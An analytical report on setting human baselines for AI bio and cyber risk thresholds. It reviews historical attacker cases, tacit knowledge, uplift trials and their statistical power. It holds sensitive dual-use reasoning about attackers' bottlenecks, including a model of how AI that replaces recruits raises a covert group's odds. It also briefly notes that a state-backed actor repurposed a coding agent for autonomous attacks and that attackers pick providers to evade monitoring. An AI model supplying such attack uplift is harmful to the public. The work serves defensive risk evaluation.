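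For FrontierMath, the lab used the pooled score of 35% on the competition problems, but it could easily have used the average team's score of 19% or Epoch AI's adjusted estimate of 52% for the full benchmark. Replacing 35% with 19% in the formula lowers the estimated capability by 0.83/α. If α were 2, the drop would be about 0.42, almost exactly the gap between the committee and the single expert. The PRBench figure would offset some of this drop, but the choice of pooling rule could account for much of the committee's lead.

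The evidence for top performers is no better, consisting of one leading GeoBench player and one mathematician with three gold medals from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The mathematician's score covers all levels of MATH, but the lab applied it only to the hardest level. That score probably doesn't explain the group's high position, since leading models had already passed 90% on the hardest problems by 2025. The figure of 4.53 may therefore depend largely on the GeoBench player, whose skill at recognising places in photographs doesn't indicate how a leading virologist compares with a team.

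No benchmark in the lab's main analysis has scores from more than one of these three groups, so the ranking of the groups depends entirely on how models performed on each test and on the assumption that one scale fits both models and people. The lab found that this assumption often fails. It removed 8 of 38 benchmarks because tasks that are easy for people can be hard for AI. When it put them back, the average human ranked above the domain expert. The lab acknowledges that most groups have only two to four scores and says it needs more data.

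A better test would give the same questions, with the same time limit, to individual experts, teams of those experts and a few top performers. FrontierMath's organisers had scores only for teams, and TasteVal tested only individual experts. The VCT came closest because it included both, but the published summaries don't describe the teams well enough for another evaluator to repeat the comparison.

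## Do the people a threshold guards against work in teams?

The best-documented attempts to make biological weapons were made by teams, most of which failed or achieved little. The main exception is an attack that investigators attributed to one highly experienced insider. Hackers work both alone and in organised groups. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) shows that company frameworks assume a similar range of actors, including individuals, "small cells" and state programmes with expert teams. The right baseline depends on what each kind of attacker lacks, because a model adds danger only by supplying it.

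### Aum Shinrikyo: a rich group with a small team

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese doomsday cult with the most extensive biological weapons programme of any known non-state group. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, some two dozen properties there, and offices in three other countries. It spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, but its biological attacks apparently harmed nobody, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. But its nerve gas attacks in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 20 people and made thousands ill, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

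*オウム真理教* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), the Japanese edition of a study first published in English in 2011, is the fullest account of Aum Shinrikyo's weapons programme. It draws on interviews with former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. Despite the cult's size, a small group of senior members did most of the important weapons work. This made the programme easier to keep secret but severely limited the skills available to it. The cult also tried to do many things itself that outside suppliers could have done more efficiently.

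An evaluator who judged Aum's team only by its budget and degrees would have overestimated it. Aum had the money, and the head of its biological work had been a graduate student in virology at a leading university, but the programme worked with bacteria, which takes different practical skills. Danzig said at the launch of the English edition that such work requires "a hands-on feel", whereas trained chemists can rely more on written instructions.

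The cult's hierarchy caused further process losses. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, could assign money and people to the programme quickly, but those with authority were poorly placed to make technical decisions. Senior members also exaggerated their projects' progress to please Asahara.

Police pressure disrupted the work even though the police pursued the cult only half-heartedly. In 1990 they arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, without knowing that the cult was building weapons facilities on the land. According to Bleek, the cult thought the arrests meant a raid was imminent and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. It resumed the biological work in 1992.

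Bleek warns against generalising from such an eccentric group. He attributes its failure as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task, so a more competent group might get further. The cult also faced so many obstacles that removing any one of them would probably not have been enough for it to succeed. Danzig and colleagues draw a less comforting lesson from the cult's persistence through repeated accidents and failures.

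### The 2001 letters: one person with an institution's training

In 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and members of Congress, killing five people. The FBI attributed the attack to one scientist who had worked for many years at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. The scientist died before any trial, and a National Research Council review found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the material came from.

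If the FBI was right, the attacker worked alone but had acquired the necessary skill over a whole career in a large organisation, using its equipment. The number of attackers and their skill are therefore separate questions. Frameworks often pair "individual" with "novice", but a lone attacker can be an expert, and Aum's team were mostly beginners. An experienced insider may need little help from a model to repeat familiar work, so an uplift trial with novices would reveal almost nothing about this kind of attacker. OpenAI's Critical threshold, which assumes an expert who wants to make something new, is more relevant.

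### What held back state programmes

In her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, compared the weapons programmes of Iraq, South Africa, Aum and, on a larger scale, the United States and the Soviet Union. She argues that tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain through practice and can't easily put into words, and management that allowed them to share it mattered more than barriers of information, materials and equipment.

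In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley illustrates tacit knowledge with an example from physics. Soviet scientists measuring the quality of sapphire reported such good results that Western scientists suspected them of inventing the numbers. After the Cold War, a Russian visitor showed British colleagues the trick, which was to hang the sapphire from a greased thread. Human skin oil worked better than animal grease. Even then, the British scientists needed about a year to achieve the same results.

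Skilled scientists had similar trouble when they moved into weapons work. One Soviet facility recruited leading virologists from a nearby university in the 1970s, and they took about five years to learn the work, even with teachers from another weapons facility. Former American weapons scientists, who had started without such teachers, told Ouagrham-Gormley that they had needed about two decades.

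She also distinguishes knowledge that one person holds from knowledge that a team holds jointly. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments paid former weapons scientists to stay at their old institutes so that they would not sell their skills abroad. She came to think this could backfire where the knowledge was held jointly, because it kept dangerous teams together. For the same reason, five experts who meet on the day of a test are a poor stand-in for an established state team, though they may resemble a newly formed covert group quite well.

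Secrecy makes all this harder because it restricts the spread of knowledge inside a programme, as Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (an earlier article with the same title as the book). A scientist with a problem may not know that a colleague elsewhere has solved it. Leaders also promote trusted people over competent ones. Iraq replaced capable scientists with loyalists, and at one point a dentist ran a facility in the South African programme.

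Her reviewers accept most of this but question how much reassurance it offers. In Eden, Egert and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (2016), the political scientist Jacques Hymans objects that the book never defines success. He argues that the anthrax that leaked from a Soviet facility in 1979 might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the town. Yet the book treats the Soviet programme as still far from a working anthrax weapon then. A team that falls short of military requirements can still be very dangerous, so "as good as a successful weapons programme" would be too high a baseline.

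Hymans also doubts that bad management explains as much as the book suggests. The Soviet programme achieved far more than Iraq's, although the book attributes similar management to both. He suggests that the Soviet programme's size and fragmentation may have protected its scientists from political interference. In the same roundtable, Philip Egert points out that terrorists can choose cheaper and more certain kinds of attack. The small number of biological attempts may partly reflect a lack of interest, so it can't be used to measure how difficult such attacks are.

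The public record is also incomplete. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that governments and companies keep key evidence about malicious actors and their technical bottlenecks confidential. Outsiders who choose a baseline from history rely on a handful of old cases, most of them failures.

### Can a model teach tacit knowledge?

If tacit knowledge is the main barrier, a model that only supplies information should make little difference. The dispute is about whether models can now do more. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) uses a classification by the sociologist Harry Collins, who divides tacit knowledge into three kinds:

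- **Weak:** people could put it into words, but usually pass it on in person. An example is knowing which step in a published procedure tends to go wrong.
- **Somatic:** it consists of physical skill, such as a steady and practised hand.
- **Communal:** a group holds it jointly, in its habits and shared experience.

Models have made the most obvious progress on the weak kind. OpenAI and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote a multiple-choice test with questions meant to be obscure to anyone without hands-on experience or contacts in the field. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that every model tested beat the 80th-percentile expert with a PhD, who scored 63%, but none reached the expert consensus of 80%. So in mid-2025, the models beat a strong individual baseline but not a group one. But a question with a written answer can only test knowledge that somebody has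 written down.

Those who think the barrier is overstated point to coaching by AI models. A person can describe or photograph a failed result, get a list of likely causes from the model, try again and report back. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes an analysis that found current frontier models can accurately guide a user through advanced practical work in virology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that AI systems can provide some kinds of tacit knowledge. The October update to its predecessor, the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, still described significant debate about whether this would substantially help realistic attackers.

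In the podcast interview, Ouagrham-Gormley argues that people pass on tacit skills by working side by side for months, and she doubts that a machine could learn to recognise, for example, whether cells look healthy. She also thinks that a beginner whose experiment fails can't tell whether the tool's advice was wrong or they carried it out badly.

Her doubt about visual judgment now looks too strong, because models outperform virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, where most questions include an image. Her point about beginners is harder to dismiss, because accurate guidance is useful only if the user can follow it and notice when something has gone wrong. Finding out whether beginners can do this requires uplift trials in real laboratories.

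The two sides may also be discussing different barriers. Coaching from a model can replace an absent teacher, which would help people with little tacit knowledge and speed up the practice that physical skills require. It would help much less if a leader promotes loyalists or subordinates hide their failures. If such problems stopped Aum and Iraq, a similar group could get excellent coaching and still be far from succeeding.

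### Three effects on an attacker's organisation

A model can help a lone novice, fill the one missing role in a team, or replace the team, and each effect requires a different baseline.

| Effect of the model | What the attacker lacks | Human baseline | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a lone novice | Basic knowledge and guidance | A typical expert, as an early warning | Novices with the model and novices without it |
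| Fills a missing role | One specialist | An expert in that role | Teams with the model and teams with a human specialist |
| Replaces the team | Several skills, and the labour to use them | An interacting team | One person with the model and a whole team, on the whole project |

For the novice, an individual baseline is enough, and a model that beats the typical expert should go on to an uplift trial.

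When a model substitutes for a missing team member, the baseline should be as skilled as the person the team needs, who is not always a world-leading specialist. Aum lacked experience with its chosen organisms that many working scientists have. A threshold that counts only the replacement of top experts would miss a model that could supply that experience. This omission would be justified only if attackers could easily recruit ordinary experts, and Aum's history suggests that they can't.

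Replacing the whole team would demand the most of a model, which would have to cover every specialty, keep track of the project and decide what to do when a stage fails. Comparing a model with one expert on one task provides little evidence about whether it could do this. In laboratory work, somebody also has to handle the materials, so replacing a whole team is more plausible for work done entirely on computers.

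### Why recruits are a risk to the group

A model also differs from a human specialist in that the group doesn't have to recruit it. Anyone a group approaches may refuse and call the police, and anyone who joins may later talk or leave. Danzig and colleagues describe how Asahara had a member killed in 1989 because the man wanted to leave and might have told the police about a death the cult had concealed.

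Suppose that each recruit has a probability q of exposing the group, independently of the others. With n recruits, the group stays hidden with probability

(1 − q)ⁿ.

In the five-step project described earlier, a team with a specialist for each step had a 59% chance of success. One of those specialists organises the project and recruits the other four. If q is 30%, the group stays hidden with probability 0.7⁴, or 24%, and its overall chance of success is 0.24 × 0.59, or about 14%. If a model replaces one recruit and performs exactly as well, the organiser needs only three recruits, and the overall chance rises to about 20%.

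A lone generalist with a 50% chance at each step succeeds only 3% of the time. A model that raised the chance at each step to 70% would raise the generalist's overall success rate to 17%, slightly above the human team's 14%. An evaluator who compared only ability would compare 17% with the team's 59% and conclude that the generalist was still far below a team. A team baseline can therefore be too high for attackers who have to stay hidden.

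| Route | Recruits | Success if undetected | Overall, q = 10% | Overall, q = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five human specialists | 4 | 59% | 39% | 14% |
| Four specialists and a model | 3 | 59% | 43% | 20% |
| Generalist with a model | 0 | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Generalist alone | 0 | 3% | 3% | 3% |

Nobody has measured q, and it must vary greatly. A state recruiting its own citizens risks much less exposure than a criminal approaching strangers, and Aum kept its programmes going for years by relying on devoted followers. The table also leaves out the risk that a person working alone is caught, although purchases and conversations with a model can leave traces.

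### Organised hackers and lone operators

States are behind many of the most serious cyberattacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and the organisations around it in the year to May 2026, according to its head, Richard Horne. About 75% were believed to involve state actors, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. That figure covers only incidents serious enough for the agency to manage, so it doesn't describe hackers in general.

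In its outlook to 2027, the NCSC considers it almost certain that most threat groups other than states will use or adapt commercial and open-source models. It thinks capable open-source models probably make it easier to build similar models and specialised tools, for both attack and defence. It expects the most significant development to be AI that helps find and exploit weaknesses in software.

Such tools could let individuals do what used to take a crew, or let existing crews do more. Anthropic's data on misuse of its own models don't show which is happening. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* reports that 67.3% of 832 accounts used AI to write malicious software, while 6.5% used it to help them move through networks they had already entered. But an account may belong to one person or to a member of a large group. The data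 also include a state-sponsored actor that turned Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, into an autonomous attack platform. In that case, the model took over some of an existing team's work.

Hackers can also get help without recruiting anyone. They rent tools and buy stolen passwords from strangers, so a hacker working alone may benefit from the work of many people who don't know what the target is. This makes the line between an individual and a team less clear than in laboratory work and weakens the argument that needing colleagues will expose an attacker.

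For routine attacks on poorly defended targets, the useful comparison is a lone operator with and without the model. For attacks on infrastructure, it is a professional team, because such teams already carry out many of these attacks. OpenAI avoids the choice by describing the target's defences in its cyber thresholds, but the number of people needed still affects the danger. If one person with a model can carry out an attack that only a state team could before, many more people become capable of it, even if the attack is no more sophisticated.

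The chance of catching a lone operator depends partly on which model they use. Anthropic can only see misuse of its own models, and Mishcon de Reya notes that more sophisticated attackers may choose other providers or open-source models to avoid Anthropic's monitoring.

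## What have uplift trials found, and did they test teams?

Nearly all published uplift trials have tested people working alone. In these trials, AI models greatly improved novices' answers to computer-based biology questions, but made little measurable difference to how many novices finished a laboratory project. Among the few trials involving teams, a 2024 study by RAND, an American research institute, compared small teams with and without models, but had only four teams in each condition. In 2026, Anthropic gave a model to several teams but did not test similar teams without it.

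### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial so far. Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, gave 153 novices access to a well-equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Most were undergraduates, half came from biological subjects, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions.

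The organisers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The models were the best available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4 and o3, without the filters that normally block hazardous requests. GPT-5 became available in August. Everyone worked alone. The organisers blocked email and messaging, and participants could read online forums but not post questions. They received goals without instructions and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

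The trial's three core tasks, out of five, were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. In the table, a ratio above 1 means that people with models did better.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (about 0.97–1.60) |
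| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (about 1.02–1.60) |
| All three core tasks, pooled estimate | | | 1.32 (0.69–2.35) |
| A typical task, pooled estimate | | | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) |

The two intervals for growing cells are approximations based on the number of successes. The pooled estimates come from a statistical model that combines results from all five tasks and allows for differences in skill between participants. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

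The first row shows the trial's main outcome. Only nine people finished all three tasks, so chance could easily have produced the small difference between the groups. The interval includes both a large reduction in success and more than a doubling. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* avoids "uplift" as a general label because the word implies an improvement that trials do not always find, and this trial did not clearly find one in its main outcome.

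People with models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant among all participants. Growing cells came closest (P = 0.059), and people with models succeeded about six days sooner. The difference was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions (P = 0.025). That is weak evidence, because Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests. They also used one-sided tests, which can detect only an improvement and give roughly half the P value of the usual two-sided test.

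Models helped more clearly with partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and 21 of those steps were completed by a larger share of the people with models than of those without. Some of the people with models might have finished the tasks with more time, but we can't tell from the trial how many.

The low completion rates also made the trial less informative than planned. Its organisers had assumed that 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the group with models would finish, and outside forecasters were also too optimistic. Because so few people in the internet-only group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success.

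The trial still rules out very large effects. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest designing uplift trials to detect the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold increase. All the intervals in the table end well below five. A fivefold increase is therefore unlikely for novices like these working alone with mid-2025 models, though a doubling remains possible.

The participants' experience suggests why the models did not help more. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often made mistakes in the DNA task, and novices didn't know enough to notice them. About 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image for the model to examine. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

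The internet-only group also did better at growing cells than the organisers had expected. The task requires sterile technique and the ability to judge whether cells look healthy, which Ouagrham-Gormley had given as an example of a skill people learn by working side by side. More than half of the group learned enough without a teacher or a model. Some tacit skills may therefore be less of a barrier than the history of weapons programmes suggests, at least in a modern laboratory with online videos.

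A smaller trial's results were more favourable to the model, but the evidence was weaker. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recruited ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory and gave them about three days to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein. Five used OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and five used the internet alone. Three people with the model succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one without it. If the model made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, four people with the model had succeeded, compared with either two or three without it (the paper is inconsistent about which).

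The Los Alamos participants worked separately, but an expert helped anyone who got stuck, so both groups were more like novices with a mentor than novices on their own. This probably narrowed the gap between the two groups, since an expert can give some of the same help as a model.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift trials should focus on how models help, because people vary too much for tests of statistical significance to be useful. Watching people closely revealed problems that a success rate would not show. In early sessions, for example, a version of ChatGPT that accepted video and audio kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. But a company deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold also needs to know how large the effect is, and ten people are too few to estimate that.

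### Novices at a computer

With models from the same period, novices gained much more on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, from February 2026, tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology tasks. Ten had backgrounds outside science and alternated between working with and without models. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and most did a single task, either with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

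Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17% with models, a roughly 3.4-fold increase. The main reported result, that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), appears to be a ratio of odds, meaning the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. The effect is much larger than in the laboratory by either measure.

The study had expert scores for four of the eight sets, and novices with models outperformed the experts on three of them, including the VCT. On a set about human pathogens, novices scored 10% without models and 41% with them, while experts scored 31%. On a set about molecular biology, experts scored 33% and novices with models scored 25%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except AI and colleagues. In ordinary work, an expert with a difficult question might well ask a colleague,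 so a novice who outscores these experts could still do worse than two experts working together.

Novices gained nothing from models on one long virology exercise, scoring 53% with them and 58% without. The organisers had given everyone the most important scientific paper for it. Perhaps much of the help models usually give is finding such a paper and explaining why it matters. If so, a model would add less to a team that includes someone who knows the literature.

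Models working alone often outscored the novices who used them. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, on which novices with models scored 28%, compared with 21% for the best model alone. But a few participants found questions from this test online, so the difference may not reflect successful collaboration.

The computer-based study and the Active Site trial probably had such different results because novices can copy a model's correct answer into a test, but in a laboratory they also have to carry out the work. A large gain on a written test is therefore weak evidence about laboratory work. It is better evidence about hacking or AI research, which also take place on a computer, although real projects in those fields last much longer than 13 hours.

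### Planning exercises

Researchers can't ask people to build a weapon, so in some trials participants write a plan and experts grade it. The early trials found little uplift. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, RAND, 2024) reported on 12 cells of three people playing attackers. Each person had up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Four cells used only the internet, four also had a language model, and four also had a different one. All the plans had serious flaws. Average scores were slightly lower with one model and slightly higher with the other than with the internet alone, but neither difference was statistically significant.

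RAND's design remains unusual because it compared teams that had a model with teams that did not. But it had only four teams per condition. By the usual approximation, a trial of that size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least two standard deviations, which would move an average team above about 98% of the teams without a model. The models also refused some requests and are now several generations old. The study is a useful precedent for testing teams, but it provides almost no evidence about current models.

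OpenAI's trial, published early in 2024 in *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-Aided Biological Threat Creation*, tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, all working alone. About half of each group had GPT-4 and the internet, and the rest had only the internet. Graders scored the accuracy and completeness of their answers out of 10. GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, and average completeness by 0.82 and 0.41 points. None of these differences was statistically significant, but they suggest that experts may gain at least as much as less skilled people, perhaps because they ask better questions and recognise useful answers.

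Anthropic ran a planning trial before it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, describes the trial in *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of its comparison of seven companies. According to the institute, "groups of 8-10 participants" had up to two days to write a plan. These groups were the samples that Anthropic compared, rather than teams. One had only the internet, and the other also had Claude. The results contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stronger safeguards. Anthropic later explained that it could no longer confidently rule out the model helping people with basic scientific training. In July 2025, the institute listed no uplift trial for the other six companies, including OpenAI, whose 2024 trial it apparently considered too old to count.

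In 2026, Anthropic increasingly tested people with doctorates. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes participants in the model's uplift trials as doctoral-level biologists without weapons expertise. In a virology exercise, biologists with the model scored an average of 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. But *Section 2*, from the same notes, reports that nobody produced a complete protocol. Plans written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 is unlikely to have been less useful than its predecessor, so the difference between those two models may mostly reflect small samples or changes in who took part.

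In a more recent and smaller trial of Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic compared seven chemists with doctorates who had the model with three who had only the internet. All ten worked independently. Those with the model did better, and participants generally rated its help as moderate. With only three people in the control group, one unusually good or bad chemist could change the result considerably.

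### Teams with a model, but none without

Anthropic also ran a trial of Mythos 5 with five teams of three. Each team had a biologist with a doctorate, a person with operational experience and an experienced user of AI models. These teams were close to the actor Anthropic assumes in its threshold for novel weapons. Each team planned a catastrophic scenario on paper. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps.

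No team worked without the model, so the trial could not measure uplift directly and relied on participants' and graders' opinions of how much the model had helped. Such opinions can be unreliable. Over the eight weeks of the Active Site trial, people without models became more confident that a model would have helped them, while people with models became less confident that theirs had.

The five teams also chose the same general type of agent. If a shared model leads teams towards the same ideas, their successes and failures become less independent, so five teams provide less information than five independent teams would. Pooling their plans would also add less than pooling plans that took different approaches.

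In a separate exercise with a beneficial purpose, Anthropic tested whether the model could make up for missing expertise. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect rice against a hypothetical engineered disease. Three were plant disease specialists, two of them world-leading, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs outperformed all three specialist pairs. The graders estimated that such work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

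Anthropic considered this exercise its strongest evidence that Mythos 5 could substitute for scarce expertise. But if specialists and generalists were equally good with the model, generalists would take the top two places 20% of the time by chance, and they would still do so fairly often if specialists were slightly better. Every pair had the model, so we don't know how far ahead the specialists would have been without it. Their advantage may have been small in an exercise that lasted only two days.

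Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Mythos 5.1 with two specialist pairs and three generalist pairs, and reported in September 2026 that the specialists scored slightly higher this time. The graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' submissions from the generalists', and the strongest generalist pair outscored one specialist pair on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but again nobody was tested without it. The two exercises suggest that the model narrows the gap between generalists and specialists, but eleven pairs are too few to measure by how much.

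Anthropic judged Mythos 5, like Mythos 5.1, to be below the threshold for novel weapons, but found the decision much harder than for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially increase their chances of success. The evidence for this judgment about team uplift came from expert opinion and exercises without controls.

The human references in these assessments are mostly individuals. Anthropic's expert testers rated Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1 means help comparable to a junior specialist's, 3 to a knowledgeable specialist's, and 4 to a world-leading expert's. No score refers to a team. The biologists gave the model a median of 2, and according to Anthropic, no expert has yet given any model a 4.

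In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 on average exceeded the 75th percentile of the 57 job candidates on both parts of the sequence-design test, and the 90th at predicting how sequences would perform. One of its eight attempts produced a better design than any candidate's. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the later model, estimates that the candidates had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. If so, the model would compare more favourably if both had equal resources.

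### Why so few trials test teams

A team produces one result between its members, so the team is the unit of analysis. If 40 people work in ten teams, the researchers have ten results to compare. Scoring each member separately helps only partly, because teammates influence each other. If teams have m members and the correlation between teammates' scores is ρ, then N people provide about as much information as

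N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

people working alone. With teams of four and a correlation of 0.5, the 153 people in the Active Site trial would have counted as about 61.

The number of teams a trial needs depends on the effect it should detect. If a proportion p₁ of teams succeed without the model and p₂ succeed with it, each condition needs about

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

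teams, where p̄ is the average of p₁ and p₂. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to a power of 80%. To tell a success rate of 5% from one of 25%, a trial needs 49 teams in each condition. That means 98 teams, or 392 people in teams of four. A trial of individuals with the same success rates would need only 98 people.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least 95% power, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. The same comparison would then need 80 teams in each condition, or 640 people in total. Smaller effects require much larger trials. If the model only doubled the success rate, from 5% to 10%, a trial with 80% power would need 435 teams in each condition, or nearly 3,500 people in total.

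No trial has come close to 49 teams in each condition.

| Trial | Unit | Units with a model | Units without |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Cell of three | 8 (4 for each model) | 4 |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Individual | About 50 | About 50 |
| Los Alamos, 2025 | Individual | 5 | 5 |
| Active Site, 2025 | Individual | 77 | 76 |
| Mythos 5, chemistry | Individual | 7 | 3 |
| Mythos 5, catastrophic scenario | Team of three | 5 | 0 |
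| Mythos 5, rice disease | Pair | 6 | 0 |
| Mythos 5.1, rice disease | Pair | 5 | 0 |

Cost is the most obvious obstacle. If 392 people each used all the laboratory time that Active Site's participants had, they would work about 61,000 hours. At $40 an hour, roughly what Liu and colleagues paid their experts, wages alone would exceed $2.4 million. The organisers would also need laboratory space for 98 teams and enough qualified people who were free at the same time.

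Teams are also more vulnerable to dropouts. Of Active Site's 153 participants, 25 left early or missed too many sessions. If the same proportion dropped out of teams of four, independently of one another, only about half the teams would still be complete at the end. An incomplete team may have lost the only person with a particular skill. Researchers would have to decide in advance whether to replace people who leave or let their teams continue without them.

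Long trials also produce results about old models. Active Site finished its laboratory work in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026, after developers had released stronger models. A trial with 98 teams would probably take longer to organise. Participants may also not represent the assumed actor well. McCaslin and colleagues warn that employees of AI companies may have more technical skill than many of the people a threshold is meant to stop. They recommend recording participants' education, biological background and experience with AI, because nobody yet understands how uplift depends on them. Researchers testing teams would also have to record how the members' skills fit together.

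Some designs need fewer people. Grading each plan on a scale gives more information than recording only success or failure. If the model improved scores by one standard deviation, about 16 teams in each condition would give 80% power, or 128 people in teams of four. On short tasks, each team could also work both with and without the model on different problems, as the ten non-scientists in the February 2026 study did. This removes much of the variation between teams. This design would not suit an eight-week project, because a team would remember in the second half what it had learned in the first.

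### From individual uplift to team uplift

A trial of individuals measures how much a model helps one person, and a team may gain more or less. When people already do well without the model, a team usually gains less. In the Active Site trial, models raised the chance of growing cells successfully from 55.3% to 68.8%, a ratio of about 1.24. If four such people worked separately and their failures were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 96.0% without models and 99.1% with them. The ratio falls to 1.03 because the group would nearly always succeed without models.

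On a difficult step, the relative uplift is almost as large for a team as for an individual. If a model raises one person's chance of success from 5% to 10%, it raises the chance that at least one of four people succeeds from 18.5% to 34.4%, which is still nearly double. Researchers can't tell which of these cases applies from individuals' overall success rate. They need to know the results for each step and which skills a real team would already have.

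Trials of novices with similar skills can't measure how much a team would gain from a model that supplies a skill the team lacks. A trial could compare teams given a model with teams given a human specialist, but it would also need teams with neither, to check that lacking the specialist held them back.

Teams may also make better use of a model. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. A team may need only one member to notice an error, as long as the others listen. If each of four people has an independent 30% chance of noticing it, the chance that at least one does is 76%. But a model could also give all four the same wrong idea, which they might then trust more because they agree.

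Individual trials also leave out process losses, because someone working alone has no colleagues to coordinate with. A model might reduce these losses by keeping records, dividing up the work and explaining one specialist's results to another. It might also increase them if each team member follows separate advice and nobody checks whether the parts fit together. Either effect could be large in a project that lasts for months.

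The Active Site trial tested only individuals, so its lack of a clear result is weak evidence about teams. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons covers "individuals or groups". A group of graduates with different skills might succeed where nearly all these novices failed, and might also gain more from a model. The novices in the computer-based study made large gains, but they started from very low scores, so the study doesn't show that an expert team would benefit as much.

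## How well have experts forecast uplift?

Where there are no trials, companies rely on expert judgement, as Anthropic did when it estimated how much Claude Mythos 5 could help well-resourced teams. Two surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute show how wrong such judgement can be. Experts overestimated by years how long models would take to match a team of virologists on a written test, but they also greatly overestimated how much models would help novices in a laboratory.

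Risk analysts still depend on experts. A formula that converted a model's capabilities directly into a level of risk would be better, but the links between the two are too complex for one, according to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). The paper instead asks experts to estimate each part of a harmful scenario at several levels of capability, an approach it compares with practice in the nuclear power industry.

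### A team's test score as a warning sign

According to TIME, the institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters between December 2024 and February 2025. It asked them for the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then described 13 capabilities that models might have by early 2026 and asked how each would change their estimates.

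The median expert put the annual risk of such an epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model matched the top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). The superforecasters gave similar answers. If the annual risk stayed constant for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher one.

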